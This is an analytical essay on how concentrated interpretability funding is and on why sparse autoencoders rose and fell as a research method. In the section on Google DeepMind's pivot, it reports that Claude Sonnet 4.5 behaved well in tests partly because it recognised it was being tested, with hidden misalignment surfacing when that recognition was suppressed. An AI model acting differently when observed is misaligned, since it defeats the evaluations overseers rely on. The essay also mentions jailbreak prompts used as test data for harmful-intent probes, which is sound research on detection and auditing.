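These shares give an index (*H*) of 0.53. Tracing the money back to its original donors makes the funding look more concentrated. If Open Philanthropy supplied 45% of the money for all the LTFF grants in the table, as it did for the LTFF overall in 2022, its share rises to 77% and *H* to 0.61. Adding $3.6 million for the 2021 call, an estimate that assumes all its winners received equal amounts, raises *H* to 0.71.

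Other omissions make the funding look more concentrated than it is. The LTFF made many small interpretability grants that are not in the table. Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group, which does substantial interpretability research, and adding the full amount to the original table would lower *H* to 0.46. Schmidt Sciences is missing because it had not announced any awards from its interpretability call. If it makes even five $1 million grants, it will overtake both the LTFF and Tallinn.

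Open Philanthropy accounts for more than half of the funding in each of these versions. This is consistent with a wider estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, who wrote in early 2025 that Good Ventures supplied over 50% of philanthropic funding for AI safety. A share of one half alone makes *H* at least 0.25.

All of these figures exclude public money, such as the NSF grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which was several times larger than Open Philanthropy's grants to the same university.

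### A disputed count from 2024

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written by someone outside Open Philanthropy in the autumn of 2024, attempts a broader count. It excludes policy grants and sorts the others in the grants database by subject, usually from their names alone. The work took a few hours and, as the analysis acknowledges, definitely contains errors.

In the count, technical safety grants for 2024 totaled $28 million, of which 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do. The remaining $9 million or so covered interpretability and every other subject. Excluding evaluations, the total fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the author projected $10.8 million for 2024.

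One of Open Philanthropy's technical grantmakers agreed with most of the analysis, and explained that many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals. But the year had two months left and some approved grants were not yet on the website, so the $28 million was an underestimate and not directly comparable with figures for earlier years. The grantmaker also thought that evaluations could persuade people to invest in safeguards, even though evaluations do not make a model safer themselves.

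The later figures support the objection about missing grants. Coefficient Giving put its technical team's 2024 total at $40 million. If none of the additional $12 million was for evaluations, evaluations still made up 48% of the budget. The 2022 figure also looks doubtful as a measure of technical research. The team's head had estimated about $25 million for that year, less than half of the count's total even after evaluations are removed from it. The count included training and other work to build the field, which may explain much of the difference.

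### Concentrated judgment

Funding can be more or less concentrated than the judgment about where it should go. Tallinn was SFF's main donor in 2025, but twelve evaluators advised him. Conversely, a hundred donors could all follow the same adviser.

Open Philanthropy's technical grants have depended on very few people. Nick Beckstead and two colleagues left the programme in 2021. For a while nobody was in charge overall. Holden Karnofsky handled the larger grants and Asya Bergal the smaller ones, including those from the 2021 call for proposals. A new head began making grants in October 2022 and soon had to work full-time on projects that had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. The team still gave much more per year in 2022 and 2023 than in the preceding years, when it had more staff.

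Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new team to supplement the one full-time grantmaker, later wrote that the shortage of grantmakers had limited technical grants too much. He added that staff who looked for missed opportunities found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. More grantmakers might therefore help by developing projects as well as by reading more applications.

Mendel (2025) reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the new team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to exceed $140 million in 2025, with only three grant investigators. That is about $47 million per investigator for 2025. In a job advertisement from the same period, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving also gave the number of investigators as three, and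 told applicants that the team would rely significantly on their personal views about individual grants, and often about entire research agendas.

One grantmaker, Mendel, may have mattered most to the team's interpretability funding. A colleague replied to his post that without him the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory. The colleague explained that Mendel had contributed to those sections of the 2025 call, which attracted better proposals, and had suggested improvements to applicants. He could also assess proposals faster and felt more comfortable defending them, so the team funded a wider range of work. Both writers were trying to recruit grantmakers, so they had a reason to emphasize how much one person can do. Still, the colleague had seen the decisions being made and gave specific reasons.

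A grantmaker can also change what an applicant asks for. Mendel described a researcher who requested $10,000 for computing. After several conversations in which Mendel encouraged more ambitious plans, the researcher and a colleague received $1 million and later founded a software verification company. The project was not about interpretability, but Mendel was also talking to interpretability researchers.

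By November 2026, MATS listed four members of the technical team as mentors: two programme officers (Mendel and Max Nadeau), a chief of staff and an operations associate. The team may have other members who do not mentor. With two programme officers from the field, interpretability probably has an informed reader, but the two may share some assumptions about which approaches are promising.

In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, predicted that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually meant the money would go unspent for another year. A commenter who had been an SFF evaluator found this hard to understand, because SFF's temporary evaluators distribute millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The commenter could name five organizations, including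 MATS and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million, and argued that Coefficient Giving could copy SFF's method if it works and that SFF should stop using it if it doesn't.

The post's author replied that a good organization might lack money because it wants other funders, has recently received a grant, or is waiting for an investigation. It might also be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Most new staff on the author's team would be planning new projects and looking for founders, which takes much longer than assessing applications. This answers part of the objection, but an existing organization waiting for an investigation could still benefit from a quicker, rougher process.

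### New sources of money

Some organizations now have several large funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR AI obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. It lists five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which an association of AI companies supports. It does not give the amount each committed.

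FAR AI's five named funders may not have given comparable amounts. Good Ventures lists two grants to FAR AI in April 2025, of $6,650,000 and $2,420,253, and SFF recommended $919,000 that year. If these are part of a total of $30 million, Coefficient Giving supplied at least 30%. The index would be about 0.24 if the other three funders divided the rest equally, but about 0.94 if Coefficient Giving supplied nearly all of the rest. Both Good Ventures grants were for outreach and building the field, so even the exact shares would be weak evidence of who pays for FAR AI's interpretability research.

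The British-led Alignment Project adds some public money and another group of decision-makers. But Schmidt Sciences is one of its backers, so counting the project's £27 million as an entirely new source would make the field's funding look more diverse than it is.

The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger source of funding. One of its three initial programmes, AI Resilience, supports technical ways to reduce the risks of AI, but some of the foundation's largest announcements have been for other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. The foundation has also hired from established funders, including Trefethen from Coefficient Giving and the former head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, so its money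 will not necessarily bring new opinions about research.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 created a potentially even larger source. In September, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, had linked the next wave of safety funding to the expected offerings by AI companies. The money would come in three forms, which Canelakes (2026), in *Voluntary, revocable*, described:

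| Source | Estimated value | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November | No timetable for giving it away |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion, plus about $53 billion in company matches, at $95 a share | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Seven co-founders' pledges of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the offering price | Not legally binding, and up to 365 days before they can sell |

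The Public Benefit Fund may do little for outside interpretability researchers. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explained that it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has both commercial and public value. It cited large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people as examples of what the fund might do.

Employees' gifts are more promising. A tenth of 1% of their pledged shares, before any match, would be worth $23 million, more than twice the total in the table of funders above. If hundreds of employees chose projects independently, funding could become much less concentrated. But they may rely on the same few advisers. Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom have billions of dollars to give.

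Some people in AI safety worry that donors from Anthropic will prefer technical research in the company's style to work that criticizes AI companies or tries to slow them down. Their donations could bring interpretability more money but less variety. Olah, as one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, could become a funder of the field.

None of this had reduced concentration by the end of November 2026. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will probably put them in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual deadline for passing the money on. Employees might also choose global health or animal welfare over AI safety.

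### Donors who invested in Anthropic

The older funders have ties to Anthropic too. According to the company's 2021 announcement, Tallinn led its first investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part. The donors behind SFF, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences have therefore all held stakes in a company with a large interpretability team.

A donor who has invested in Anthropic has a possible conflict of interest. They might prefer research that makes the company's models easier to sell, or be less willing to fund a study that embarrasses it. Similarity between a donor's grants and Anthropic's research would be weak evidence of such a bias, because someone who believed in Anthropic's approach to safety from the start might have bought shares and funded similar work elsewhere for the same reason.

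The investments also make the funders less financially independent of one another. The concentration index counts Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt as separate sources, but a fall in Anthropic's share price could reduce what all three can give, to the extent they still own shares. It would also shrink gifts from Anthropic's employees and founders. A laboratory that raised money from several of these donors to reduce its risk could still see them cut back in the same year.

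## Did funding change which methods were pursued?

No interpretability funder has awarded grants at random and compared recipients with rejected applicants. Economists have come closer to such an experiment in other sciences, mostly biomedicine, and their results suggest what to look for in interpretability.

### Evidence from other sciences

In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers studied funding calls in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

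Myers also estimated the cost of changing a scientist's direction, using the money each call offered, its similarity to scientists' earlier work, and whether they applied. Scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million before taking on a project that differed by 30% from their earlier work, much more than the NIH's common grants provide. Similarity to their own work mattered far more to them than money. Being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). But Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) found that targeted calls seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

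Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives researchers years of freedom and tolerates early failures, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. They identified 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995 and followed their work through 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009). The institute's scientists produced more highly cited work and explored more new topics. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers will branch out only if they believe "short-term failure will not be punished." However, the institute chose people it expected to do well, and comparing them with scientists who had similar past records may not fully correct for that.

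Longer grants may encourage only some researchers to take risks. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics how hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on researchers without tenure. Both longer grants and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed.

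There is less causal evidence on whether funders should concentrate their money. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers, of which 24 measured how grant size relates to research performance. Most of those 24 found that returns level off or diminish above some threshold, which varies by field and country. This is a reason to spread money among more groups, but these studies measured performance, not the variety of research. *The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice*, which uses data on 65,000 grants from seven British research councils and fifteen Danish funders, links both concentrated funding and funding for chosen themes to a narrower range of topics.

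Myers's estimate implies that interpretability funders have offered too little to move established scientists very far. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call both capped grants at $1 million. The comparison is rough because a biomedical scientist who changes topic may need new equipment, animals and staff, whereas an interpretability researcher mostly needs new code. People entering the field have even less to give up. Logan Smith, for instance, moved from building language-model tools to studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a stipend of $40,000 every six months.

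Grants should therefore affect newcomers more than professors, and calls for proposals should mostly attract people who were already doing similar work. The short stipends common in interpretability are nearly the opposite of the Howard Hughes model, because they reward work that produces a result within months, even if the funder values long-term research.

### How sparse autoencoders became popular

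SAEs are a good test case because companies, grantees and students all worked on them, and opinion about them changed within a few years. In his section of the 2021 call, Olah had asked for ways to "unfold" a network into neurons with single meanings. Two papers made SAEs popular in 2023, one posted by Hoagy Cunningham, Smith and colleagues in September and the other, *Towards Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic in October.

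The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had backed Smith before the switch to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Smith's team might not have produced its paper without that money. But Anthropic needed no grant and published its own SAE work only weeks later, so SAEs would probably have reached the field at about the same time anyway.

Companies then did the largest studies. In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In May Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The largest of its three SAEs had 34 million features, according to a glossary by the software company Klu (2026). That year OpenAI also trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Google released Gemma Scope.

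Interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) kept growing even as some philanthropic funders became more reluctant to support mechanistic interpretability. By early 2024 the LTFF had made it harder for projects in the area to get grants, and MATS soon planned to take fewer mentors from it. Garriga-Alonso recalled in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that researchers were excited about SAEs in 2023 and especially in 2024. By March 2025 there was enough research on them for a long review article, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*.

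### The tests that lowered expectations

Google DeepMind's team published the best-known negative results in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). They tested whether SAEs were useful for a task that other people cared about, detecting harmful intent in a user's request. They hoped that a probe built from a few SAE features would ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and so work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests.

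The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples, using activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless requests looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The final test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not seen in training.

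| Method | Familiar examples | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| Probe using one SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training examples | Below the linear probe |
| Probe using about 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than on familiar examples |

The SAEs were originally trained on general text, so the researchers trained them further on chat conversations, which closed only about half of the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the activations as the SAE reconstructed them. On unfamiliar examples, it scored 0.048 lower than a probe trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the SAE trained further on chat. The SAE's reconstructions had evidently lost some of the information the probe needed.

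The task could not have shown a large advantage for SAEs, because the linear probe was already almost perfect. The researchers had expected any advantage to appear on unfamiliar examples, but the SAEs did worse there. They could not tell why. Harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, or the model may represent it in a way that the SAEs failed to capture.

SAEs did help in one respect, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected the data, which also helped the ordinary probe.

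Lewis Smith and colleagues said this experiment alone would not have made them change course, but other researchers were finding much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets and found that simple baselines could match them, even at spotting flaws in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

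The evidence on steering was more mixed. AxBench, a benchmark whose authors include Christopher Potts and Atticus Geiger, found that even simple baselines beat SAEs. Other researchers argued in a reply that SAEs can outperform those baselines, and Yonatan Belinkov's group argued that SAEs steer well if researchers pick the right features. Open Philanthropy had funded people on both sides, with grants to Potts, Geiger and Belinkov.

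Google DeepMind's team reduced its fundamental research on SAEs and wrote that the field was probably over-invested in them. Eight months later, the team gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal and proposed measuring progress on tasks that stand in for a real safety problem (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Nanda presented the change at about the same time in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

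Their main example was an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model was good at recognizing that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than ordinary steering, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

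Nanda and colleagues also criticized their own work in 2024. They had mostly measured how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, without knowing how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. They still considered SAEs a powerful way to discover things that nobody had thought to look for, but they recommended that researchers who know what they want to study build a dataset for it.

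Researchers still use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as a popular tool and compares them with random baselines, because a model's true features are unknown and SAEs can't be checked against them directly. Google released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its team reported negative results on SAEs, and outside groups published new SAE designs and audits in 2026. By then SAEs were one tool among several, and few researchers expected them to make a whole model readable.

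### What researchers published in 2025

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* gives a rough picture of the field in 2025, listing about 200 outputs. Of these, 44 are on sparse coding (mostly SAEs and related methods), 33 on reverse engineering, 14 on how models develop during training, and 3 on causal abstraction.

The review, which Coefficient Giving paid for, covered a single year, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the counts can't show how quickly any method grew. A reader also found invented titles attached to working links in a section on another subject, which is a reason to treat the lists with some caution. The counts also depend on how the review categorizes work. "Pragmatic interpretability" has only three outputs, but lie detection, concept monitoring and steering have separate entries with 37 outputs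 between them.

On its *Sparse Coding* and *Reverse engineering* pages, the Shallow Review estimates that 50 to 100 people worked full time on sparse coding and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering, which had fewer outputs. If these estimates are even roughly right, a researcher who wanted to publish quickly had a reason to choose sparse autoencoders.

Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS fellows, co-wrote 12 of the outputs on sparse coding and 2 of those on reverse engineering. In contrast, 5 outputs on sparse coding and 8 on reverse engineering have at least one author among six researchers who led groups with Open Philanthropy grants: David Bau, Belinkov, Geiger, Potts, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. Open Philanthropy's best-known academic grantees were evidently not the main source of research on SAEs.

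### Four explanations

At least four things could explain why so many researchers took up SAEs and then became more sceptical of them. Each explanation predicts a different order of events and different behaviour by groups without philanthropic funding.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Groups without philanthropic money |
|---|---|---|
| Grants led | Grants for SAE research come before the rise in interest | Adopt SAEs later or less often |
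| Company laboratories led | Outside research follows the companies' papers and releases | Company teams adopt SAEs early and do the largest studies |
| Cheap tools and publishable projects drew students | Outside research grows once tools are free, and continues after leading teams lose interest | Unfunded students use SAEs too |
| Funders and researchers responded to the same results | Both change course soon after new findings | Change course at about the same time as grantees |

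The timing and scale of funding both count against the claim that grants led the field to adopt sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Funders paid for early work, but the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants just before the year of greatest excitement about SAEs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all took up SAEs without grants, on a scale that no interpretability grant could have covered. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals had anticipated the idea, but Anthropic didn't need a grant to pursue it.

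Grants may still have had an indirect effect by funding researchers' training. MATS lists Kantamneni and colleagues' negative paper on SAEs among its fellows' work, and Coefficient Giving supplied nearly all of MATS's listed donations in 2025. If many of Nanda's other SAE papers were also fellowship projects, philanthropy paid for much of the research while Nanda, a company employee, chose the topics. The same money supported research both promoting and criticizing SAEs.

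The rise of SAEs fits the view that company laboratories led. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also puts companies at the centre of a history of mechanistic interpretability. Amodei credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand networks from the inside, but admits that working at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has coloured this account. The view that companies led does not explain well why outsiders kept publishing SAE research after Google DeepMind had cut back.

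Free tools explain that better. A student could download Google's SAEs, run a short experiment and write a paper, even after Google's own researchers had moved on to other work. Interpretability was attracting students even before SAEs became popular. Segerie (2023) reports in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that 14 of the 16 final projects on the ARENA course in June 2023 were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, another safety organization, drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. But free SAEs can't explain how the excitement began, because the first important papers came before them.

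The best explanation for the turn against SAEs is that funders and researchers were responding to the same results. AxBench and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues both appeared in early 2025. Open Philanthropy published its call in February, asking for black-box baselines and favouring alternatives to SAEs. Google DeepMind, which had no grant to lose, reached a similar conclusion and announced its own change in March. Schmidt Sciences' stricter baseline rule came a year later, too late to have caused the turn.

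Funders and researchers talk to one another, so it is hard to tell whether they are responding to the same results or persuading each other. Jake Mendel, the grantmaker who helped write Open Philanthropy's call, was one of the people who commented on a draft of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a later defence of reverse engineering by an OpenAI researcher. A grantmaker's opinion could affect a research plan even without a grant.

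On this evidence, SAEs became popular mostly because of companies' work and early results, and researchers lost confidence in them mostly because of later results. Free tools help explain why the research continued. Grants specifically for SAE research seem to have mattered least, though grants might matter more for a method that no company wanted to develop.

### The charge of too much money

Some critics think interpretability received far too much support. Segerie's main complaint was that too many newcomers to AI safety worked on it. He thought interpretability was an excellent way to interest them in AI safety, but that most of them should then work on something else. He admitted that he had steered too many students towards it himself. He was less confident that too many senior researchers worked on it.

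In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued more broadly that companies and research institutes had spent years and millions of dollars on mechanistic interpretability with "roughly nonexistent" returns. In one of their examples, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task. Those parts performed less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so the explanation was incomplete.

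They also doubted that the goal was achievable, because a leading model's weights can fill terabytes, while a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow. Compressing the weights into such an explanation would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They wanted support for the field to depend on its record rather than on the opinions of "Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

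The compression argument is strongest against complete reverse engineering and weaker against partial explanation, because an engineer can find a fault in a program without holding all of its code in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott favoured representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped to develop. This method also depends on a model's internals, since its users read and alter patterns across many neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with other interpretability researchers largely about which internals to study.

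The critics did not show that grantmakers were responsible for the wasted effort. Several of their examples, including the 70-billion-parameter study and the SAE research that Google DeepMind cut back, came from company laboratories. Clearly traceable philanthropic grants for interpretability since 2022 total about $9 million, excluding MATS and the 2021 call, a small fraction of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety in 2025. The charge of overinvestment is therefore more convincing about researchers' time than about grant money. The LTFF and MATS had both partly accepted the charge by 2024.

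### The charge of too little ambition

Other researchers worry that the field is now giving up on understanding models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that an approach that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, especially on future models that differ from current ones. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time.

OpenAI had just published an example of more ambitious work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which describes training models whose internal steps are simpler and easier to trace. In a well-known 2022 study, the explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The OpenAI researchers could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because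 they built new models to be understandable, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

The author also thought incentives worked against rigor. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of whether an explanation is right, so researchers use easier tests, and a paper with a more rigorous result may look less impressive than an older one. A critic in the discussion of *The pragmatic interpretability trap* made a related complaint about black-box baselines. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but reviewers compare the results with those of methods that don't require it. Projects that beat the baseline survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

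One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have struggled even more if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and said their team disagreed about how many. But they argued that curiosity-driven work was already over-represented because researchers enjoy it.

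A critic of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that full understanding was possible, since a model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. But the critic liked most of the research the paper recommended and wanted it to continue, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest.

There is little sign that funders left ambitious work as a whole short of money. OpenAI funded the research on sparse circuits, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call invited research on small models and on decomposing a network's weights. A university group has fewer funding options, particularly if its work has no connection to deception and so falls outside Schmidt Sciences' call. Funders rarely publish the proposals they reject, so the number of good ones that failed for this reason is unknown.

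### Two lines that grants may have kept alive

Philanthropy is more likely to have sustained developmental interpretability, the study of how structures form inside a model during training. Researchers in this area often use singular learning theory. Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded about $2.4 million, including some matching pledges, to Timaeus, the main organization devoted to this approach.

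No large company has given the approach nearly as much attention as three of them gave SAEs. If the grants had stopped, Timaeus would have had no obvious commercial funder to replace them, and several researchers would probably have taken other jobs. The mathematics would still have existed, since academics had developed singular learning theory before Timaeus was founded. Some of the 14 outputs in the Shallow Review's category come from other approaches to studying training. The grants probably did more to create a full-time team than to introduce the idea.

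That team has had some influence on other researchers. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* includes singular learning theory among its promising directions. Nanda and colleagues said they would welcome a complex method based on it if researchers could show that it worked on an important task. This interest from company researchers suggests that the grants kept open an option that others value, though it does not show that the approach will succeed.

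The case that funding changed which methods were pursued is weaker for causal abstraction, in which researchers test simple causal models of a network. Geiger and others had developed it in universities before Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 for Geiger's group. The Shallow Review lists three outputs for causal abstraction, but this understates its reach, because Geiger is also an author of three outputs on reverse engineering and two on sparse coding. Without the grant, the work would probably have continued on ordinary academic funding, but with fewer people and without the mentorship programme the grant paid for.
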